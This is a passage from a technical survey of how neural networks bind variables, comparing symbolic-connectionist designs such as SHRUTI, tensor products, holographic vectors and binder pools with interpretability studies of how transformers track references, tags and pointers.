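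The last two rows are also relevant to the binary codes that Pinkas and Cohen left untested. Binary codes helped overall. They raised the number of problems solved from 15 to 40 on one set of 40 blocks-world problems, but lowered it from 16 to 12 on another set about planetary rovers. These results come from a SAT solver, so a neural network might respond differently to the more complicated constraints.

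### What does the neural version add?

Resolution provers such as Vampire and E keep variables in a stronger sense than any of these encodings. They store each rule once and don't need a limit on proof length or term depth set in advance. They can also reuse a derived rule for any object, which the binder network can't do. Many provers use SAT solvers for ground subproblems, but they don't need to ground the whole knowledge base. They are the better tool for someone who only wants a proof.

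The binder network can rank proofs and tolerate contradictory knowledge, but so can a MaxSAT solver working on the same weighted clauses. The network adds simple units that update without central control, spare binders that might replace damaged ones, and weights that can improve with practice. Published measurements exist only for the improvement with practice, and they come from the planning network with one binder per block.

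Even there, grounding limits what the network can learn. In the symmetric network, each ground clause has its own penalty. If the network breaks a rule about block 2 at step 3, learning strengthens that copy of the rule but doesn't change the copy for block 4, so the network has to train on many arrangements before all the copies improve. Eisenhofer and colleagues found a similar weakness in UPCoP, where what the SAT solver learned from one copy of a clause did not carry over well to the others. They later built another prover, hopCoP, with its own method of learning from failures.

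Markov logic avoids this by giving all the ground copies of a rule one shared weight. A binder network could do the same, so that learning from a mistake with one block would improve the rule for every block. Pinkas and Cohen mention convolution, a common way of sharing weights in neural networks, among the ideas they had not yet tried.

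## What other binding mechanisms have been proposed, and how much logic can they carry?

The binder network can express a great deal, but it has to search for its bindings, and the search can get stuck. Other networks bind without such a search, using timing, multiplication or gates. Most of them handle a smaller part of first-order logic, sometimes by design. The fact loves(John, Mary) is a convenient test because a network must distinguish it from loves(Mary, John).

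### Firing in the same time slot

Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, used timing. In their system, later known as SHRUTI, active units fire short pulses in a steady rhythm, and an object fills a slot of a predicate when the two units fire together. With pulses of 1 millisecond repeated every 10 milliseconds, loves(John, Mary) might look like this:

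| Unit | Fires at (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| John | 1, 11, 21, … |
| First slot of "loves" | 1, 11, 21, … |
| Mary | 5, 15, 25, … |
| Second slot of "loves" | 5, 15, 25, … |

For loves(Mary, John), the two slots of "loves" swap firing times. If John also owns a book, the "owner" slot fires along with John, so any number of bindings to the same object can share one firing time. The number of different objects is limited. Ten pulses fit into each period, but because timing is imperfect, Shastri and Ajjanagadde thought seven objects was a realistic maximum. They calculated that if each link shifted a pulse by up to 5% of its width, the pulses for seven objects would stay separate over a chain of four links in the worst case, and those for five objects over ten links.

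A rule is a set of wires between slots. For "if x gives y the object z, then y owns z", one wire joins the recipient slot of "gives" to the owner slot of "owns", and another joins their object slots. The network answers questions by running its rules backwards. To check whether Mary can sell a book, it passes the pulses for Mary and the book to the slots of "owns", then to those of "gives" and "buys". A stored fact that John gave Mary the book matches this pattern, and a "yes" travels back to the question. All the rules work in parallel, so the time depends on the length of the shortest proof, not on the number of rules. The number of units grows linearly with the number of rules and facts.

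This version cannot handle the grandparent rule. Working backwards from GrandParent(Carol, Anne), the network checks Parent(Carol, y) and Parent(y, Anne). But y has no value yet, and so no time slot, which means nothing forces the two conditions to use the same value for y. If Carol is Dave's parent and Ben is Anne's, the network could wrongly conclude that Carol is Anne's grandparent. Shastri and Ajjanagadde therefore required any variable that occurs more than once in a rule's conditions to also occur in its conclusion and get a value from the query. A forward version, which starts from the facts, avoids the problem because both occurrences of y already have time slots that the network can compare.

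The grandparent rule also needs two instances of Parent, but the basic system allows only one instance of each predicate at a time. Mani and Shastri (1992), in *A Connectionist Solution to the Multiple Instantiation Problem Using Temporal Synchrony*, gave each predicate several banks of units (three is a reasonable number). A switch sends each new instance to a free bank and filters out duplicates. This allows limited recursion and inferences such as "Mary is older than John's father, so Mary is older than John".

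To handle nested terms, Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggested giving mother(Tom) an unused time slot of its own, but they did not implement this. The term mother(mother(Anne)) would then use three of the seven time slots, one each for Anne, her mother and her grandmother.

The main benefit of timing is that it saves units. Aaronson (1991) pointed out in *Dynamic Fact Communication Mechanism* that a network could instead have a separate copy of every unit for each time slot. With seven time slots, it would be seven times as large, though presumably also seven times as fast.

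### Passing codes along the wires

ROBIN, which Trent Lange and Michael Dyer presented in 1989, sends codes instead of rhythms through the network. Each constant has a permanent code, called its signature. If John's is 01 and Mary's is 10, loves(John, Mary) puts 01 in the first slot and 10 in the second, and a rule copies the codes from one predicate's slots to another's. With 100,000 objects, every slot needs at least 17 on-off units.

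Shastri and Ajjanagadde objected that this amounts to sending names around the network. The nodes have to store and compare long codes or very precise numbers, whereas a neuron-like unit should only send a level of activity. But they noted that the codes could be much shorter if the network gave them only to the objects in the current problem, and that a time slot serves the same purpose as such a temporary code.

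Leon Barrett, Jerome Feldman and Liam Mac Dermed developed short signatures in 2008 as an alternative to SHRUTI's timing. Like the binary codes for binders, these signatures save units. For example, three units can represent seven objects. The simulated network could also unify variables and represent several instances of a predicate, which removed two of SHRUTI's main restrictions.

### Multiplying vectors

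Paul Smolensky's tensor product, published in 1990, represents both slots and fillers as vectors. To bind two vectors, it multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and it adds the results for different bindings together. Suppose the first slot of "loves" is (1, 1), the second slot is (1, −1), John is (3, 1) and Mary is (2, 5). Then loves(John, Mary) is:

| | John in the first slot | Mary in the second slot | Sum |
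|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top row | 3, 1 | 2, 5 | 5, 6 |
| Bottom row | 3, 1 | −2, −5 | 1, −4 |

Multiplying the rows of the sum by 1 and 1, adding them, and dividing by 2 gives (3, 1), which is John, the filler of the first slot. Multiplying the rows by 1 and −1 instead gives (2, 5), which is Mary. The answers are exact because the two slot vectors are at right angles to each other. For loves(Mary, John), the bottom row of the sum would be (−1, 4). A fuller version would also have a role for the predicate, so each role vector would need at least three numbers.

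Nesting makes these representations grow. With 100 numbers in each vector, one binding has 10,000 numbers. Binding the result into a slot of a larger expression takes 1 million, and another level takes 100 million. Shorter role vectors slow the growth, but even with three numbers per role, the size triples at each level. Smolensky acknowledged the problem. Eliasmith, in the draft book chapter *Biological cognition*, suspects that it is the main reason few modellers adopted tensor products. A network would also have to handle representations of different sizes, perhaps when the size of the next one isn't known in advance.

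Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations keep every vector the same length. They bind with circular convolution, which adds up groups of the products that a tensor product would store separately. In the simplest case, binding a filler to a slot just shifts its numbers to the right, with those that fall off the end returning at the front. Let John be (1, 1, 1, −1) and Mary be (1, 1, −1, 1), and let the first slot shift a vector by one place and the second by three:

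- John in the first slot: (−1, 1, 1, 1)
- Mary in the second slot: (1, −1, 1, 1)
- loves(John, Mary), the sum: (0, 0, 2, 2)

To recover the lover, the network shifts the sum back by one place. This gives (0, 2, 2, 0), which is John plus some noise left over from Mary. In a step called clean-up, the network then compares the result with every stored name by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. John scores 4 and Mary 0, so the answer is John. Clean-up fails if the network also stores a name, Sue, whose vector is (−1, 1, 1, 1), because Sue scores 4 too.

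Real systems avoid most such ties by using long random vectors. With n numbers in each vector and m leftover bindings, a typical wrong name scores about √(m/n), while the right one scores about 1. For 2,400 numbers and two leftover bindings, the typical wrong score is about 0.03. For 100 leftover bindings it is about 0.2, and the best-scoring wrong name in a vocabulary of 60,000 would reach about 0.8, close to the right name's score. As the structure grows, the vectors stay the same size but the errors increase.

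An operation on these vectors can work like applying a rule. Shifting (0, 0, 2, 2) by two places gives (2, 2, 0, 0), which is the code for loves(Mary, John). The same shift swaps the lover and the loved for any two people, without identifying them, so it acts like the rule "if x loves y, then y loves x". In a longer example from Eliasmith, a single multiplication turns "the dog chases the boy" into "the boy hugs the dog", apart from some noise. Jane Neumann showed in 2001 that a network can also learn such an operation from examples.

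The grandparent rule is harder because it has to check that the same person fills two slots, and multiplying by a fixed vector makes no comparisons. If the network stores the rule's two Parent facts by adding them together, it also can't tell which parent belongs with which child. A network with a single set of units for Parent has the same problem, and so do tensor products. Binding each fact, or each of its roles, to another vector that serves as a tag solves this.

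Eliasmith uses tags of this kind for the sentence "The dog chasing the boy caused the boy to fall", where the roles belong to different verbs. A simulated network of 10,000 neurons correctly answered who fell and what caused the fall. It also correctly answered that the little star was beside the big star, a case of Jackendoff's problem of 2. Eliasmith estimates that vectors need about 2,400 numbers to represent large structures with an adult vocabulary. Binding two of them would then take about 240,000 neurons, which would fit into less than 1.5 square millimetres of cortex. These figures cover only binding. Eliasmith leaves largely open how to convert sentences into vectors and questions into the right operations.

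### Gates on a blackboard

The neural blackboard that van der Velde and de Kamps described in 2006 has one permanent group of neurons for each word and a stock of temporary groups for grammatical parts such as nouns and verbs. For loves(John, Mary), John connects to noun group N1, "loves" to verb group V1, and Mary to noun group N2. N1 then connects to V1 as its agent, and N2 connects to V1 as its theme, the one who is loved. The connections already exist, but gates normally keep them closed. A small memory circuit at each gate stays active as long as the binding lasts.

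The network answers "Whom does John love?" by activating "John" and "loves" and opening the theme gates, so that activity flows from V1 through N2 to Mary. To store "Mary loves Sue" as well, it uses a second verb group and two more noun groups. Mary's single permanent group connects to a noun group in each fact. Other kinds of temporary group let the network represent clauses inside other clauses.

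This arrangement closely resembles a pool of binders and needs a similar number of connections. Each word needs a possible connection to every temporary group of the right type, so 10,000 nouns and 100 noun groups take a million gated connections. The main difference is that a separate control system forms the bindings by opening gates in an order that follows the sentence, whereas the binder network forms them by searching for a state that satisfies its constraints. The blackboard can use simple rules by redirecting questions, for instance from what Mary owns to what someone gave her. But it was designed to represent sentences and has no general procedure for building proofs.

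### Networks that only unify

Another group of networks concentrates on unification, for example of loves(x, Mary) with loves(John, y). Each version pays for this in a different way:

- Andreas Stolcke's network of 1989 treats unification as matching two graphs. It works on feature structures, the labelled graphs that linguists use to record properties such as "plural", and not on logical clauses.
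- Steffen Hölldobler's network of 1990 works out which parts of two terms must be equal, and which other parts must be equal as a result. The number of parallel steps grows at most linearly with the size of the terms, and two steps are enough if only one term contains variables. But its units stand for symbols at particular positions, so the designer has to fix the size of the terms in advance.
- Volker Weber's network of 1992 represents terms as patterns over shared units. This saves units, but the network has to keep similar patterns apart.
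- Ekaterina Komendantskaya's networks of 2011 encode each expression as a single whole number and carry out one step of ordinary unification with each step of error-correction learning. They are exact, but longer expressions need larger numbers, so they have the same trouble with precision as the core method.

All four can handle nested terms, which SHRUTI could not. But unification is only one step in a proof, and something else has to choose which clauses to unify and keep track of the results.

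### Learning to use pointers

In all these designs, a person worked out how the network should bind. *Indirection and symbol-like processing in the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia* (Kriete, Noelle and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a network could learn much of this from experience. The model is based on the prefrontal cortex, which holds information in mind, and the basal ganglia, which act as gates. Its prefrontal cortex consists of small patches called stripes. Some stripes store words, and others belong to roles and store the address of a word's stripe.

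For "John loves Mary", the network might put John in stripe 4 and Mary in stripe 2. The agent's stripe stores the address "4" and the patient's stripe stores "2". When the network has to output the agent, the address "4" opens the gate of stripe 4, which releases John. Computer scientists call this use of a stored address to retrieve content indirection.

Kriete and colleagues used ten words, each of which could be the agent, verb or patient, giving 1,000 possible sentences. They trained the networks on 200 of these sentences until at least 95% of the answers were correct, then tested the networks in three ways. The easiest test used new sentences, but every word had appeared in every role during training. Another used pairs of words that had never occurred in the same training sentence. The hardest used sentences whose patient was one of two words that had never been patients in training.

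| Network | New sentences | New pairs of words | Words in a new role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Stripes that store words by role | Good | Poor | Poor |
| The same with output gates | Good | Good | Poor |
| Pointers | Good | Good | Good |

Output gates helped with new pairs because they let only one word at a time influence the answer, so the network didn't learn that certain words never go together. Only pointers helped with words in a new role. They let the patient's stripe learn just the addresses and retrieve whatever was stored there, instead of learning to represent each word separately.

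The result shows that a network can learn to use pointers if it starts with a suitable structure. Kriete and colleagues supplied the two sets of stripes, the connections between them, the form of the addresses and the role of each word. The network learned which words to store where and when to open the gates. It can point only to places it has used before, and it can't nest pointers to any depth. The task involved no inference.

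Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* that part of the frontal cortex represents actions as symbols. This makes symbol-like processing there more plausible, but a symbol for an action is not a pointer to another group of neurons.

### Binding by strengthening connections

*A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* (Müller, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2020) describes a network of spiking neurons that needs much less special structure and starts with sparse random connections. One region, the content space, has 1,000 excitatory neurons and represents each word by an assembly, a group of neurons that fire together. Each role has its own region of 2,000 excitatory neurons, which inhibition normally keeps silent.

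To record that John is the agent, the network activates John's assembly and lifts the inhibition on the agent region. A new assembly forms there, and the connections between the two assemblies strengthen in both directions. An assembly for Mary forms in the patient region in the same way. For a few seconds afterwards, the neurons in these new assemblies fire more easily than others, so lifting the inhibition on the agent region again reactivates its most recent assembly, which in turn reactivates John's.

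Müller and colleagues tested recall after five seconds, with five words and 250 trials. A simple classifier that read the activity of the content space misidentified the word in 0.9% of trials. The network could also copy a word from one role to another and compare the words in two roles. Both operations go through the content space, so the network doesn't need a direct circuit between every pair of roles.

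The network was small, and it filled up quickly:

| Words stored | Recall errors |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 2.5% |
| 35 | 11.3% |
| 40 | 46.1% |

Müller and colleagues expect a larger network to store more words, but regard its recall performance as an open question. They sketched but didn't simulate how the model might combine a verb and its patient into a phrase. They also left open how the brain decides which region to release from inhibition.

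Müller and colleagues compared their model with a brain-imaging study by Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene, in which participants read sentences such as "The truck hit the ball". Activity in one part of the temporal cortex showed which noun was the agent, and activity in another part showed which was the patient. The model gave the same result, even for pairs of words that were not in the classifier's training data. Müller and colleagues argue that this counts against pointers whose activity is the same whatever they point to. The result doesn't rule out the stripes of Kriete and colleagues, since an address might carry some information about its contents, or the scans might have picked up the stripes that store the words.

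### Training the output

In 2019, Ivan Vankov and Jeffrey Bowers took a simpler approach and trained standard networks to output a symbolic code. The code has several slots for symbols, and units that record how the slots relate to one another. For loves(John, Mary), the slots might contain "loves", "John" and "Mary", while the other units record that John's slot fills the first role of "loves" and Mary's fills the second. Binders store much the same information in their symbol and arc crossbars.

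In two simulations, the networks learned to produce these codes and generalised to new combinations of familiar elements. Learning the codes also helped them generalise in non-symbolic outputs. Vankov and Bowers therefore questioned whether a network needs a special binding mechanism or just suitable training. But somebody has to design the code and supply correct examples of it, and the number of slots limits the size of the structures it can represent. The simulations also didn't test whether networks can use the codes to prove anything.

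### How much logic each one can carry

| Mechanism | Nested terms | Several instances of one predicate | Rules with variables | What controls the bindings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time slots (SHRUTI) | Planned, with a time slot for each term | One, or about three with extra banks | If-then rules, with limits on repeated variables | Fixed wiring |
| Short signatures | Possible in principle, with a code for each term | Yes | If-then rules, with unification | Fixed wiring |
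| Tensor products | Yes, but the size multiplies at each level | Yes, with tags | Operations on a whole structure | A separate system |
| Holographic vectors | Yes, with growing noise | Yes, with tags | Operations on a whole structure | A separate system |
| Neural blackboard | Clauses within clauses | Yes, while groups are free | Simple ones, by redirecting questions | Gates, run by a separate system |
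| Unification networks | Yes | Yes, as separate terms | The matching step only | A fixed procedure |
| Learned indirection | Not to any depth | Not tested | Not tested | Learned gates |
| Assembly projections | Sketched, not simulated | Not tested | Not tested | Inhibition, lifted from outside |
| Slot codes | As far as the slots allow | As far as the slots allow | Not tested | Learned from examples |
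| Pool of binders | As far as the binders allow | As far as the binders allow | General clauses, in proofs of limited length | A search for low energy |

Pinkas and several co-authors see the gaps in the earlier systems as shortcomings and argue that networks with fixed links are fast because they can express less.

Shastri and Ajjanagadde accepted this from the start and defended it. They compared a general system that draws every valid inference in time proportional to the length of its proof to a perpetual motion machine. They wanted to explain the inferences people make within a few hundred milliseconds, such as understanding why the wolf in *Little Red Riding Hood* waits when it hears woodcutters nearby. To show that people have limits too, they invited sceptics to read "Susan loves Tom, John loves Lisa, Tom loves Mary, and Clara loves Tom" once and then say who loves whom.

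Kriete and colleagues defend the limits of their pointers in a similar way, and Eliasmith considers it an advantage that holographic vectors make mistakes, because people do as well. These defenses are reasonable if the goal is to explain human thought, provided the networks fail on the same problems as people. They don't help someone who needs a network to prove theorems, where the restrictions on repeated variables and nested terms are serious. The grandparent rule is enough to show these restrictions.

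The last row of the table also describes more a design than a tested system, since the planning experiments used neither a shared pool nor nested terms. The learned pointers and assemblies handle much less logic, but their designers measured how well they bind. SHRUTI quickly answers questions within its limits, with no risk of getting stuck in a local minimum.

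## Do trained transformers bind variables with pointers of their own?

Kriete and colleagues built a network with a separate store for addresses and let it learn to use them. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, have no such store. They have a general lookup operation called attention, and researchers have studied small and large transformers to see whether they use attention to bind variables.

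### Attention as lookup

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. It keeps a vector for each token and adds information to that vector in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. In each head, learned matrices turn every token's vector into query, key and value vectors.

To update token i, the head multiplies its query by the key of every available token j, which gives a score for each. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to those with higher scores:

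output for i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe an attention head as two circuits. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what it copies.

Take this small program:

a = 5
b = a
c = b
c = ?

An idealised transformer could answer in four steps:

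1. One layer copies each variable's name from the left of the equals sign to the token on the right. The 5 now carries the name a, the right-hand a carries the name b, and the right-hand b carries the name c.
2. In the next layer, the right-hand a has a query that matches the key of the 5, so it receives the value 5.
3. The right-hand b finds the token that carries the name b, and copies the 5 from there.
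4. The c in the question finds the token that carries the name c, and copies the 5 again.

A crossbar for 26 variables, each bound to one of ten digits or to another variable, would need about 900 units. Attention doesn't need a separate unit for each possible binding, such as "b is bound to 5", because the same matrices work for any name and any value. It does calculate a weight for every pair of tokens. The table of these weights resembles the arc crossbar of a binder network, since the entry in row i, column j shows how strongly token i points to token j. A transformer calculates this pattern in one step, while a binder network has to search for it.

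An attention head in a language model makes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens, since each token is compared only with itself and earlier tokens. Following each link in a chain takes another layer, so the network can follow only a limited number of links in a single pass.

The pointing is also soft, meaning that every definition receives some weight. If the matching key scores 5 and all the others score 0, the match receives 98.7% of the weight among three definitions but only 13% among 1,000. With 1,000 definitions, the output is therefore mostly a mixture of wrong values, though a score of 10 would raise the match's share to 96%.

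### A small transformer learns to follow chains

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on programs like this one. Each program had 16 assignments, some of which formed distracting chains, and a question whose answer was one to four links away. The network had 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters. After training on 450,000 programs, it answered more than 99.9% of 49,000 new ones correctly.

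For the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and about 12% of its answers were right. It then learned to give the number on the first or second line, a shortcut that raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start there. Accuracy began to climb again after about 14,000 steps and eventually passed 99%.

To see how the trained network worked, Wu and colleagues ran it on a program and then on a copy of that program with a different number at the start of the chain. They copied the activity of one part of the network from the second run into the first. If the answer changed to the new number, that part was carrying the number.

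In programs that the shortcut could not solve, the number moved from the right-hand side of one assignment to that of the next, mostly in layers 6 to 9. One head took part in both the second and third links, which suggests that the network had learned a reusable operation. Wu and colleagues also found separate directions in the vectors for digits and for variable names. Swapping only the digit directions had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions in 87%. The names therefore work as addresses, and the number itself moves along the chain.

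The finished network still used the shortcut of sending the answer straight to the output when it was on the first line. In chains of four links, the traced signal faded after the second assignment even though the network answered correctly, so the experiment does not fully explain how the network solves the longest chains. The test programs also used the same 26 names and range of chain lengths as the training programs.

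### Why binding comes late

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) offers an explanation for the delay. Early in training, a head may give almost all its weight to common symbols such as "=". The learning signal for the correct token is proportional to the weight that token already has, which is roughly e^(−g) if its score is g below the highest score. With a gap of 5, the signal shrinks to less than 1% of its full strength, so the head corrects its largest errors very slowly.

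In a small transformer trained on artificial code, blocking the learning signal from punctuation made binding appear sooner, and adding noise to the signal from variables delayed it. Both results fit the theory.

The theory also predicts that an attention head learns to point to the next variable in a chain before it learns to fetch the final value. Zhao and Du examined the language model Pythia-1.4B at three stages of training. With English chains such as "The Alpha is the Bravo", its heads pointed to the previous link from early on, but with code this pattern developed later and less fully. These attention maps are weak evidence on their own, since Sawant and Krejčí note that a head can point to a token without the answer depending on it.

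A stronger test is to switch heads off. Zhao and Du hid variable names in real code and had two larger models fill them in, first with all their heads, then without the eight heads that pointed most strongly to variable definitions, and then without eight random heads:

| Model and language | All heads | Without binding heads | Without random heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
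| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

The binding heads matter, but both models keep most of their ability without them. Other heads may do the same job, or the models may predict many names from the surrounding code.

Zhao and Du also hold that a transformer's binding operations exist as linear subspaces, meaning sets of directions in its vectors, but they mainly cite earlier work for this. The swaps by Wu and colleagues are more direct evidence, though they come from one small network.

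### Tags that link a person to a country

Language models also bind things without being trained specifically to bind them. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Alice or Bob lives in. The models' weights can't contain the answer, because the text introduces these people for the first time.

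Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds one tag to the vectors for Alice and France and a different tag to those for Bob and Thailand. They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to exchange the tags inside a model with about 30 billion parameters, from the LLaMA family:

| Tags exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
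|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries only | 0% | 3% |
| On the people only | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags pairs Alice with Thailand, and swapping both restores the original pairs. Using random vectors in place of the tags left accuracy at 97% or more, so general disturbance to the network doesn't explain the wrong pairings.

These tags resemble SHRUTI's time slots more than pointers, because Alice and France share a temporary label and neither has to contain the other's address. The tags appeared in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, and tags from one task also worked in others. But Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

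### Position, name or pointer?

With two people, a model could simply keep track of which pair came first. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed an experiment to separate this from other methods, using two short texts:

- In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves.
- In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

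They took the activity at the last token of the second text and put it into the model while it processed the first. The new answer depends on what that activity contains:

| Content of the transferred activity | New answer |
|---|---|
| A position: the second pair | jam |
| A name: whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: pie, wherever it is | pie |

In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. Names and pointers made up for much of this imprecision. Whether a model used a name or a pointer depended on word order, because a token can't receive information from later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for Tim can't include anything about tea, so a model needs a pointer back to Tim to answer "Who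 loves tea?"

The third row of the table does not establish that the model uses a pointer, because the transferred activity might contain the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that its answer, such as "cod", appeared nowhere in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they transferred the activity from the usual layer, but it did when they transferred it from the next layer. The earlier layer therefore held a reference that the model could not resolve, and the later one held the word. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a language model uses pointers.

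Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted a model's answers with a formula that adds a broad peak around the position to two sharp peaks, one for the name and one for the pointer. The predictions scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means they match the model's probabilities exactly. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, less than giving every answer the same probability (0.50). These figures come from one task on Gemma-2-2B, a small model, though a second model gave similar results. The basic pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but only two of them were tested on all ten tasks.

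The binding also weakened in long texts. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, names had less influence, and position information almost vanished for every group in the first half of the list except the first. This may help explain why language models often miss facts in the middle of a long document.

### Rules for arbitrary words

The tasks so far link particular items, but a rule with variables has to work for any item. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can apply such a rule to random words. The model saw two examples of a pattern, either ABA ("dog tree dog") or ABB ("dog tree tree"), and had to complete a third. Llama3-70B gave the right word 95% of the time.

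Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that appear to work in sequence:

1. Heads in early layers mark each word as A or B by comparing it with the other words in its example.
2. Heads in middle layers use the examples to predict whether A or B comes next.
3. Heads in late layers find the word that currently fills that role and copy it.

In the last step, the model uses a variable to retrieve its contents, as a computer does when it follows a pointer. To show that the early heads record roles, Yang and colleagues used pairs of examples like "dog tree dog" and "tree dog dog", where the last word is the same but has a different role. Copying the heads' activity from one example into the other shifted the model towards the answer for the pattern the activity came from. Switching off the most important heads in any of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct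 answer to zero, while switching off other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were off.

The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the heads' activity also contains some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logic is the same.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such roles come from. They trained new networks on the same patterns, then changed the internal marker for the role and counted how often the answer switched to the other pattern. The answer never switched with a vocabulary of 50 words, switched in 5% of cases with 100 words, and switched in almost all cases with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate for 100 words from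 5% to 95%. Varied data therefore makes a network less likely to rely on particular words, although networks with small vocabularies also developed roles after much longer training.

A plain network without attention also reached 100% on this test, so passing it can show that a network represents abstract roles, but not that it looks them up with pointers. The plain network did equally well on a task that linked names to attributes. The result doesn't show that attention is unnecessary in general, because the plain network took about twice as many training steps, could read at most 16 tokens and had separate input weights for each position, whereas attention applies the same lookup anywhere in the text.

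The transformers in this experiment reproduced only part of the mechanism in Llama3-70B. They developed heads that marked roles, but not the heads that predict the next role and retrieve its word. Instead, they gradually rotated the vector at the last token until the part that determines the output encoded the correct word.

### Attention as vector algebra

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets attention as an approximate form of the vector binding in holographic representations. It treats keys as roles and values as fillers, so a query recovers a filler by matching its role. Each layer adds its results to the same vector, much as holographic systems add several bindings together. The paper suggests errors such as swapped variables occur when roles overlap or when a head spreads its weight over too many tokens.

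The attention equations are standard, but the interpretation is a theory. Dhayalkar proposes special binding heads, a separate memory, and ways to measure how closely a head follows this algebra, but reports no experiments with them.

The analogy is exact only without the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. The output for a query q is then Σⱼ (q · kⱼ)vⱼ, and a single matrix storing the sum of all the key–value products, which is a tensor product, could give the same result. With the softmax, no fixed-size matrix is enough in general, so the transformer keeps every key and value separately. Its memory grows with the text, but it avoids much of the noise that comes from packing many bindings into one vector.

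### A network designed around first-order rules

*Learning Language Representations with Logical Inductive Bias* (Chen, 2023) starts from logic instead. Its network, FOLNet, treats each token as a constant and stores a vector of properties for every token and a vector of relations for every pair of tokens. Each number in these vectors represents how likely a statement is to be true. Each layer applies operations modelled on if-then rules, two of which together make up ordinary attention.

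Another operation has the same form as the grandparent rule:

u(x, y) = Σₐ K(x, a) × v(a, y)

To score a relation between x and y, the network goes through every token a that could link them. K and v are relations that the network has calculated from the text. Going through every token is a soft version of full grounding, with tokens in place of people. For a text of 128 tokens and 64 relations, FOLNet stores about a million pair values in each layer, and this scoring takes about 2 million products for each relation. A rule connecting any pair of tokens with any other pair would need 128⁴ (about 268 million) combinations, so Chen left out such rules.

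FOLNet has no functions. It can represent Anne's grandmother only if the text contains a token that can stand for her.

The design improved general language understanding. On GLUE, a standard collection of tests, FOLNet averaged 87.7, compared with 83.1 for BERT, a somewhat smaller transformer trained on the same text. Adding the operation with the form of the grandparent rule raised one version's score from 85.1 to 86.2. On FOLIO, which tests first-order reasoning in English, FOLNet scored 64.2 and BERT 57.8. But with ten times as much training text, FOLNet's score stayed at 64.2, slightly below the 64.7 of RoBERTa, another transformer. A larger FOLNet scored 70.6, compared with 67.7 for the larger RoBERTa, which is still too low for its logical conclusions to be reliable.

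### References, nested terms and sound rules

There is good evidence that transformers pass references. Wu and colleagues traced a number through a chain of names, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a case in which a model had a pointer but could not resolve it. Feng and Steinhardt found tags that show models also bind by sharing labels.

None of these experiments tested the harder task of unifying nested terms. To unify Parent(mother(u), u) with Parent(y, z), a network has to bind y to a structure that contains z. The assignment chains contain only single letters and digits, and the ABA and ABB patterns contain only whole words, which have no inner structure to match. Recognising that two words in a pattern are the same resembles one part of unification, the check that a repeated variable has a single value.

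The pattern experiments come closer to showing rules with "for all". Llama3-70B applied ABA to words chosen at random, so it can't have relied on a list of cases. But a sound procedure never draws a false conclusion from true premises, and this model got 5% of its answers wrong. The network that followed chains was 99.9% accurate, but only on a sample, and it still used its first-line shortcut. The experiments therefore support general rules that usually work, but they don't establish soundness.

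### Proofs written as text

Language models nevertheless prove hard theorems about infinitely many objects. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

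A much smaller proof shows how the work is divided. In Lean, a user can state the two family rules once, with their variables, and then prove that Anne's mother's mother is her grandparent with one expression:

`rule2 (rule1 (mother Anne)) (rule1 Anne)`

The expression uses rule 1 twice, once for Anne's mother and once for Anne. The nested term is bracketed text that the model can reread. Lean works out the values of x, y and z by unification and checks that they agree. If the model wrote `rule1 Anne` in both places, y would have to be both Anne and her mother, and Lean would reject the proof.

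This arrangement avoids grounding the way a conventional theorem prover does. The rules stay general, and the language model chooses the few instances the proof uses, as a mathematician did for one early prover.

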